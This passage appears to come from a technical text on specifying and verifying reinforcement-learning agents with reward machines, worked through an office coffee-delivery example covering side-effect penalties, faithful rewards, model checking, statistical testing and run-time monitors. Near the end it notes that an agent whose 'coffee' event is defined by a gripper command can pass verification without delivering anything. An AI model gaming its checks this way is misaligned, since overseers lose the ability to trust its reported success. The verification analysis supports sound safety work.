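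A richer description also takes more computing time. When Klassen and colleagues added two irrelevant copies of every object in a storage problem, the time to prepare and find a plan with the fewest changes rose from about 8 seconds to 213 seconds. They think a better implementation could reduce this. They also note that even with better code, the description has to be detailed enough to tell whether a vase is broken.

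In the office, a penalty on side effects therefore depends on whether the description of the environment includes the water, not on whether the reward machine's vocabulary does. This is often an improvement, because a camera image may show the water even if nobody decided that water matters, whereas an event exists only if somebody defined it. But a program given only the agent's position would compute the same penalty for all 70 routes.

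### Finding out what nobody named

Abstraction makes a reward machine short enough to read. The office machine has six rows because it reduces a whole building to eight events, and rules about water, noise, blocked doors and hot coffee would each make it longer. Every specification leaves something out. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, call incomplete models inevitable because of practical limits on precise modelling. A reward function written as ordinary code would also give all 70 routes the same reward if the programmer forgot about water. A reward function learned from people's judgements might penalize the wet routes without anyone naming them, but nobody could check whether it did by reading it.

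The equal-labels result is therefore a weak reason to prefer code to a reward machine. A more useful comparison is how easily an auditor can notice what is missing. To be sure that nothing concerns water, an auditor has to read every line of the code but only eight names in the reward machine.

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise list reasons why people write incomplete goals for planners, and most of them apply to reward machines. A printed list of the event vocabulary helps with some of them. A designer who didn't know that the system could detect decorations will see the event on the list, and one who is worried about wet floors will see that there is no event for them. The list is less helpful to a designer who misunderstands what a name covers, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". It doesn't help a designer who never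 imagined the harm, or who expects the system to supply common sense.

They also suggest that building a model by hand may force people to think harder about the situation, which favours a small vocabulary written by the designer. But a large vocabulary learned from data may contain side effects that no person would have mentioned, which favours learning the vocabulary instead. They offer both arguments in a position paper, without experiments. The studies of temporal logic give some reason to doubt that reading a short list makes people think of what isn't on it, since participants often overlooked bad plans even with the map in front of them.

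A program can at least list the events that no condition in the machine mentions and prompt the designer to say whether the machine is meant to ignore them. In the office machine, these events are mail, A, B, C and D. The check becomes more useful as the vocabulary grows. If the vocabulary included "wet floor" and no one had written a rule for it, the program would list that too.

The equal-labels result suggests a test for things outside the vocabulary. An auditor can show people recordings of two runs with identical labels and ask whether they prefer one. If they do, and a faulty detector doesn't explain the difference, the vocabulary lacks an event that matters to them. With the middle square wet, a random pair of the 70 routes has a 51 percent chance of including one wet route and one dry one. With water only in the lower right corner of the block, just one route crosses it, and only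 one pair in 35 would reveal the problem. Choosing pairs that differ as much as possible would be better than drawing them at random.

People's answers could then help to locate the missing event. Most methods for learning reward machines need a vocabulary and a labelling function to start with, but the algorithm in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) needs neither. It looks for conflicts, in which the same move between two squares earned different rewards in different runs. It then looks for the smallest machine whose states explain the difference, and for the earlier moves that switch the machine from one state to another. Suppose people give 1 for a dry delivery and 0.5 for a wet one. The last step into the office then earns 1 in some runs and 0.5 in others, and with enough runs the algorithm could trace the difference back to the mopped squares. A person would still have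 to recognize the water there. With the original rewards, every delivery earns 1, so the algorithm would find no conflict between the wet and dry routes.

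## Checking the trained agent against the machine

A model checker can prove that the office machine never rewards a delivery after a breakage. The proof covers every label sequence, but it does not show which sequences the agent will produce. An agent can break decorations regularly even when the machine never rewards it for doing so, every label is true, the vocabulary contains every event that matters, and training has found the best possible policy.

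### When the best policy takes the risk

Suppose the agent has collected the coffee and can reach the office by two routes. The short route takes five steps and carries a 10 percent chance of breaking a decoration. The long route takes 20 steps and is completely safe. The reward of 1 arrives on the last step, so at the earlier discount of 0.9 per step the routes are worth

short route: 0.9 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.59

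long route: 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14.

The first 0.9 for the short route is the probability of arriving without breaking a decoration, and the powers come from discounting. As in the earlier slippery-floor example, the best policy takes the short route despite the risk, and it breaks a decoration in one delivery out of ten. In those runs the machine gives a reward of 0, as the model checker proved.

The long route is better only if the discount factor γ satisfies γ¹⁹ > 0.9 × γ⁴, which means that γ has to exceed about 0.993. A factor of 0.99, a common choice in practice, still favours the short route by 0.86 to 0.83. The threshold also depends on the risk:

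| Chance of a breakage on the short route | Discount factor above which the long route is better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.993 |
| 1% | 0.9993 |
| 0.1% | 0.99993 |

A designer who doesn't know the risk therefore can't tell which discount factor is high enough, or how large a penalty for breakage must be. If the decoration would break on the third step and the discount is 0.9, the penalty has to exceed about 5.6 when the risk is 10 percent and about 64 when it is 1 percent. Alechina and Logan's penalty of minus infinity works at any level of risk, as long as a completely safe route exists. If every route carries some risk, every delivery attempt is worth minus infinity, so the best policy is to attempt no deliveries.

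### Rewards that match the requirement

People who want their decorations intact usually care about how likely the agent is to deliver the coffee without breaking anything. That probability is 1 for the long route and 0.9 for the short route. A research project description on Grantome calls a reward "faithful" if earning more of it means a higher probability of meeting the requirement. Whether a faithful reward exists depends on the requirement and on how the learner adds up rewards over time.

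With discounting, there is no general way to construct a reward machine whose optimal policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the specification. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove this in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, even for the simple requirement of eventually reaching a goal. The designer has to fix the rewards and the discount without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. For any choice, there are probabilities under which the policy with the highest expected discounted reward is not the one most likely to reach the goal.

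In the proof, the agent chooses between two doors. The first usually leads straight to the goal but sometimes to a dead end. The second leads to a waiting room, from which the agent reaches the goal with a fixed probability at each step.

1. If the waiting room never opened, only the first door would lead to the goal, so a faithful reward would have to favour the first door by some margin.
2. Discounting makes everything that happens after a certain number of steps worth much less than that margin.
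3. Now let the waiting room open, but so rarely that the agent nearly always waits longer than that number of steps. The second door earns hardly more than before, although the agent is now certain to reach the goal eventually.
4. Let the first door lead to the dead end once in a very long while. It still earns more, but the second door has the better chance of success.

The argument applies to any discounted reward based on the history, however much memory it uses, so a larger reward machine wouldn't help. It also applies to requirements to avoid something forever.

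The result changes if the learner maximizes the average reward per step over an endless run. A machine can then give 0 until the delivery and 1 on every step after it. A successful run averages 1, however long the delivery took, and a failed run averages 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of success, which is 1 for the long route and 0.9 for the short one. Alur and colleagues prove that average rewards work for every requirement to reach a goal eventually or to avoid something forever. However, the agent has no reason to hurry, because a late delivery earns the same average as an early one.

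Repeated tasks are harder. Suppose the agent must keep delivering coffee forever. One policy delivers once every million steps and never fails, while another delivers constantly but has a 1 percent chance of getting stuck at the start. The second earns a higher average reward, even though only the first is certain to meet the requirement, because delivering so rarely earns almost the same average as never delivering. Alur and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that no single machine with average rewards is faithful to such a requirement in every environment.

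The counterexample depends on the risk of getting stuck. Kazemi, Perez and Somenzi guarantee that their average-reward method converges in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes that risk. Their guarantee covers requirements that no past event can rule out, such as making deliveries forever. They also add a second reward that chooses only between policies with the highest chance of meeting the requirement, so a designer could use it to favour speed. The guarantee does not cover an office where nobody can mend a broken decoration, or the requirement never to break one.

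Another approach turns an endless requirement into a goal to reach. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) does this for omega-regular requirements, a class that includes everything LTL can express. As Alur and colleagues describe the method, an automaton tracks the requirement, and each time it passes through an accepting state, the run has a small chance of ending in success. An agent that makes deliveries forever will eventually succeed. But an agent that makes ten deliveries and then gets stuck can also succeed by luck. If the chance is 1 percent per delivery, 9.6 percent of such runs end in success.

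A smaller probability makes undeserved success rarer, and for each environment some value is small enough, though how small depends on the environment's own probabilities. *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, a later paper by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, develops this line of work. The version that Alur and colleagues summarize gives more frequent rewards and has similar guarantees. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, object that nobody can certify a fixed setting in advance, because the learner doesn't know the environment's probabilities.

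Software can make these conditions easy to overlook. *Mungojerrie* (2021) presents a tool with several ready-made reward schemes, and states that for all but one of them, maximizing the reward also maximizes the probability of meeting the requirement. If a scheme's parameter has a threshold, this guarantee holds only if the user has set the parameter beyond that threshold, so an auditor should ask how the user chose the value.

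### What training can guarantee

A faithful reward helps only if training finds a policy that earns it. For requirements without a time limit, no algorithm can guarantee this after a fixed amount of experience. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, explain why with a pair of environments. In both, the agent has two buttons. Pressing a button usually does nothing, but with probability p, one button permanently opens the office and the other permanently locks the agent out. The agent doesn't know which button is which.

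Until a press has an effect, the agent can only guess. If the chance p that a press has an effect is one in a thousand, 1,000 presses have a 63 percent chance of showing one. If p is one in a million, that chance is 0.1 percent. Yang and colleagues show that a learner needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p) tries to keep its chance of a bad policy below δ. For a 5 percent chance, that is about 2,300 tries in the first case and 2.3 million in the second. Nobody knows p beforehand, so no fixed number of tries is always enough. In their experiments on this problem, existing algorithms needed far more experience to succeed reliably as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

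They prove that an LTL requirement is learnable with a guarantee of this kind exactly when you can always tell within a fixed number of steps whether a run meets it. "Deliver the coffee within 100 steps without breaking anything" satisfies this condition, unlike "deliver the coffee eventually". The office machine can express the 100-step requirement if the designer removes the discount, ends each episode after 100 steps and lets the policy see how many steps remain. The total reward is then 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the safe route earns 1 on average and the risky one 0.9.

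Discounted rewards are also learnable with a guarantee because distant events hardly affect them, which is also why the risky route looked better. Yang and colleagues list other options, each with a drawback. A designer who knows the smallest probability in the environment can work out how much experience is enough. An algorithm can also report how far its policy may be from the best one, but it may report only that the error is at most 1, which is trivially true.

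Chang and Bansal study an algorithm that stores an estimated chance of success for each state and action and uses no discount. They prove that, in the limit of endless training, the estimates almost surely converge to the best achievable chance of reaching the goal. The proof requires a finite environment, endless practice with every action in every state, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Every episode must also eventually end, whatever the agent does. The longest expected time to the end then limits how slowly the error shrinks, as a discount normally would. If that time is 50 steps, one exact update of all the estimates shrinks the error by at least a fiftieth, on a suitably weighted scale.

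The office does not meet the last condition because an agent can wander there indefinitely. A standard procedure fixes this by merging each region where the agent could stay forever into a single state. Chang and Bansal needed this procedure for three of their nine test models.

Their experiments also show that a trained agent's estimates can be far from correct even when its algorithm is guaranteed to converge in the limit. They prove convergence for two versions of the algorithm, which differ only in the order of their updates. The version that replays each episode backwards came close to the correct value on all nine models. On a model with 623 states, the other version still estimated the chance of success at 0 after 280 million samples, although the correct value was 1 and every training episode had reached the goal.

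An agent may earn close to the best reward and still fall far short of the requirement. With a discount factor of 0.995, the long route in the office is worth 0.909 and the short one 0.882. The long route is now the best policy, but an agent that has learned the short one earns 97 percent of the best reward and breaks a decoration in one delivery in ten. A training curve that has levelled off just below its maximum wouldn't show this. Like the earlier proof for reward machines, these proofs don't cover neural networks, so for most practical agents somebody has to examine the trained policy itself.

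### Model checking the policy

The most thorough examination computes the exact probability that the trained agent violates the requirement. It has four steps:

1. Write a model of the environment that gives, for every square and action, the possible next squares and their probabilities.
2. Form the product with the reward machine, so that each state is a pair of square and machine state.
3. Ask the policy for its action in each pair, and delete all the others.
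4. Compute the probability of reaching "broken".

After step 3, the agent has no choices left, and what happens next depends only on chance. Nobody has to understand the neural network, because the program only records its outputs. For an office with 108 squares and two ordinary machine states, the program needs at most 216 outputs, one for each combination of square and state.

Suppose the policy always moves forward along a slippery corridor with a decoration beside it, and the model contains these probabilities:

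| Position, with coffee collected | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Before the decoration | 80% past it, 10% no movement, 10% onto the decoration |
| Past the decoration | 90% into the office, 10% back before the decoration |

Let x be the probability of an eventual breakage from the first position and y from the second. Each equals the average of the probabilities at the next positions:

x = 0.1 + 0.1x + 0.8y

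y = 0.1x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.1 + 0.18x, so x = 0.1 / 0.82 ≈ 0.122. The agent breaks a decoration in 12.2 percent of deliveries. Someone who looked only at the 10 percent in the table would underestimate the risk, because the agent sometimes passes the dangerous place more than once.

A realistic model leads to thousands or millions of such equations, which tools such as Storm and Prism can solve. Chang and Bansal calculated the best achievable probability in advance for their nine test models, the largest of which has 27,766 states. This is harder than evaluating one fixed policy. But models grow quickly. The office has at most 432 pairs of square and machine state. Adding ten doors that can each be open or closed raises the maximum to 442,368, and 20 doors raise it to about 453 million. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2014), in *Lightweight Monte Carlo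 Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, give this exponential growth as the main reason to look for alternatives to exact calculation.

The policy's inputs can be a bigger obstacle than the number of states. If the agent navigates by camera, step 3 requires the image the camera would show in each state, including the lighting and background. If the agent has a recurrent network, its memory becomes part of the state, and it can be on the same square with countless different memories. An agent that tracks a probability for each machine state raises the same problem. Simplifying these inputs makes the calculation possible, but the result then applies to a simplified agent.

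The auditor also has to check the policy that people will use. During training, agents often take random actions to explore. Chang and Bansal prove that the policy of always taking the action with the highest estimate becomes optimal, but point out that the exploring policy doesn't. If the agent keeps exploring after training, the model has to include the random actions.

The answer is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If the agent has a 20 percent chance of slipping onto the decoration instead of 10, and a 70 percent chance of getting past it, the true risk is 24 percent. Small errors can matter more for tasks that never end. If a patrolling agent has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking something on each round and the modeller rounds it down to 0, the model checker will report that the agent never breaks anything. The true probability is 63 percent over 1,000 rounds, and it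 approaches 100 percent as the patrol continues. Alur and colleagues use a similar environment to show that arbitrarily small changes in probability can turn a perfectly safe policy into one that is certain to fail. A time limit reduces the problem. Over 100 rounds, the patrolling agent's true probability of breaking something is 9.5 percent.

The simple calculation above also assumes that the labels are correct. If the building's detectors are imperfect, the policy acts on the machine state produced by the reported labels, while breakages depend on what actually happens. The model can represent both by running the reward machine on the reported labels and a separate monitor on the true ones, but this also requires the detectors' error rates. The calculation covers only requirements expressed in the model's terms, so it leaves out spilled coffee unless the model includes spills.

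### Testing the agent repeatedly

Often no one has reliable probabilities for the environment, but an auditor can still run the agent many times, in a simulator or in the building, and count the violations. Legay and colleagues describe this general method, called statistical model checking. An automaton checks whether each run meets the requirement, and the share of runs that do is an estimate of the probability that the agent will meet it.

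If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a violation, we can be 95 percent confident that its true violation rate is below about 1 percent, because an agent that violated the requirement in 1 percent of runs would pass all 300 with a probability of about 4.9 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). If there is one violation in the 300 runs, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.6 percent.

An agent within the limit can still do a good deal of damage. An agent that breaks a decoration in one delivery out of 200 has a 22 percent chance of passing all 300 tests, and would then break about 50 decorations in its next 10,000 deliveries. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the auditor needs about 3,000 clean runs.

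Measuring a rate takes far more runs than ruling out a high one. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, the standard formula that Legay and colleagues use requires

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of one percentage point and 95 percent confidence, this comes to 18,445. The formula works whatever the true probability is, which makes it wasteful for rare violations.

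Choosing among several agents weakens the evidence. Suppose a team trains 20 agents that all break a decoration in one delivery out of 200, tests each of them 300 times, and keeps one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is over 99 percent, although none is safer than the others. Legay and colleagues give a corrected formula, which requires about 33,300 runs for each of the 20 agents instead of 18,445. The same correction raises the number of clean runs needed to rule out a 1 percent rate from 299 to 594. An auditor therefore has to know how many agents the team tested, including the ones it discarded.

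The result applies only to the conditions tested. If all 300 runs take place in daylight with an empty corridor, they give no bound for deliveries at night or among crowds. Drawing conditions at random helps but can miss rare bad ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of the cleaner's possible routines leads to a breakage half the time. In 300 runs, each with a different random routine, the chance of seeing a breakage is about 14 percent.

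A search that concentrates on promising cases can do better. Legay and colleagues developed one for models that leave some choices open. Their program randomly draws many ways of making those choices, runs each several times, discards the half with the least extreme results and spends the next round of runs on the rest. It stores each way of choosing as a single number, so it needs very little memory. They use the method to find the highest or lowest achievable reward, but an auditor could treat the cleaner's routine as the open choices and search for the routine that causes the most breakages. The worst routine found gives only a lower limit on the possible breakages, because the search may miss a very rare routine that causes more.

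Tests in the building itself don't need a written model of the environment, but they do need a reliable way to tell whether a decoration broke. If the agent's own detector decides this, every breakage it misses counts as a clean run. If the detector randomly misses half of all breakages, a limit of 1 percent becomes a limit of 2 percent. A person who inspects the decorations after each run avoids this problem and may also notice harm that the vocabulary doesn't cover, which an automaton can't do.

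### Monitoring the agent at work

A run-time monitor is an automaton that reads the labels while the agent works and reports a violation on the step where it occurs. The monitor from the earlier proof, with the states "intact" and "damaged", works here unchanged. It needs one lookup per step, whatever the size of the building or the neural network. The reward machine's entry into "broken" can also serve as an alarm, but the machine stops at the delivery, so only the separate monitor reports a decoration that breaks on the agent's way back.

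Whether a monitor can ever reach a verdict depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Can it report a violation? | Can it report success? |
|---|---|---|
| Never break a decoration | yes, at the breakage | no |
| Deliver the coffee eventually | no | yes, at the delivery |
| Deliver within 100 steps without a breakage | yes | yes |
| Deliver coffee again and again forever | no | no |

The third requirement is the only one in the table that is sure to get a verdict, because a fixed number of steps settles it. For the same reason, it is the only one that Yang and colleagues prove can be learned with a guarantee. Quartey (2026) makes a related point in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a thesis on robots whose behaviour people can verify, that a robot's safe behaviour so far can't establish that it will always be safe. Quartey suggests applying a safety requirement only until the agent reaches its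 goal, for example by requiring it to reach the office eventually and to break nothing until it does. A monitor can then report success at the delivery, but it still needs a deadline to catch an agent that never arrives.

A monitor reports a breakage only after the decoration has broken. To prevent breakages, a program has to intervene before the agent moves, so it needs a list of the possible moves. It first marks every combination of square and machine state in which something has broken. Then it marks every combination in which each available action might lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. While the agent works, the program blocks any action that might lead to a marked combination. Raskin and Tsai build their controller on a similar calculation, which finds the situations from which the controller can still satisfy its formula whatever the environment does.

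This protection ignores probabilities, so it blocks the short route to the office whether the risk of a breakage is 10 percent or one in a million. If no route is completely safe, the agent never delivers the coffee, just as with a penalty of minus infinity. A designer can instead allow risks below some limit, but then the program needs the probabilities again, and small risks add up over many deliveries.

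A plain monitor is the least demanding of the three checks because it assumes nothing about how the environment works. But it depends entirely on the labels, so a detector's errors can hide a breakage or stop an agent that has done nothing wrong, and an event outside the vocabulary never triggers an alarm. Someone also has to decide what happens after an alarm, because stopping at once is sensible in an empty corridor but would block other people in a doorway.

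### Correct relative to what

Quartey argues that even when a program constructs a plan to be correct, the plan is correct only relative to its specification, grounding and action model. The specification is the requirement as written. The grounding connects its words to things in the world, such as which object counts as a decoration. The action model describes what happens when the robot acts. Each can be wrong even if the proof is valid.

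In a small example from the thesis, the LTL formula F(kitchen ∧ F fridge) requires the robot to be in the kitchen at some moment and at the fridge at that moment or later. A robot that visits the fridge, then the kitchen, then the fridge again satisfies this formula, although the formula resembles the instruction "go to the kitchen, then to the fridge". If the user wanted the robot to stay away from the fridge until it had been to the kitchen, an agent could satisfy the formula in every run and still do the wrong thing. Model checking, repeated tests and a monitor would all miss the error, because all three would use the same formula.

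Grounding errors can be just as hard to notice. Quartey notes that several books may match the words "red book", so a robot can carry out a correct plan with the wrong book. A command to close the gripper is also poor evidence that the gripper holds anything. If a designer defines the event "coffee" by that command instead of by the presence of the cup, the agent can pass verification without delivering anything.

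Errors in the action model are easier to find, because tests can reveal them. The model of the slippery corridor predicts a breakage in 12.2 percent of deliveries, or about 37 in 300 runs, give or take about six. If the auditor counts 60, something in the model is wrong, perhaps the friction of the floor or the policy's response to a real camera. If the auditor counts 35, the model has some support in those conditions, and the auditor has more reason to trust its predictions for events too rare to test. The auditor has to run the tests in the real building, because a simulator built on the same probabilities would only reproduce the prediction. Even there, agreement between the model and the count is no evidence that the requirement was right, because both use the same requirement.
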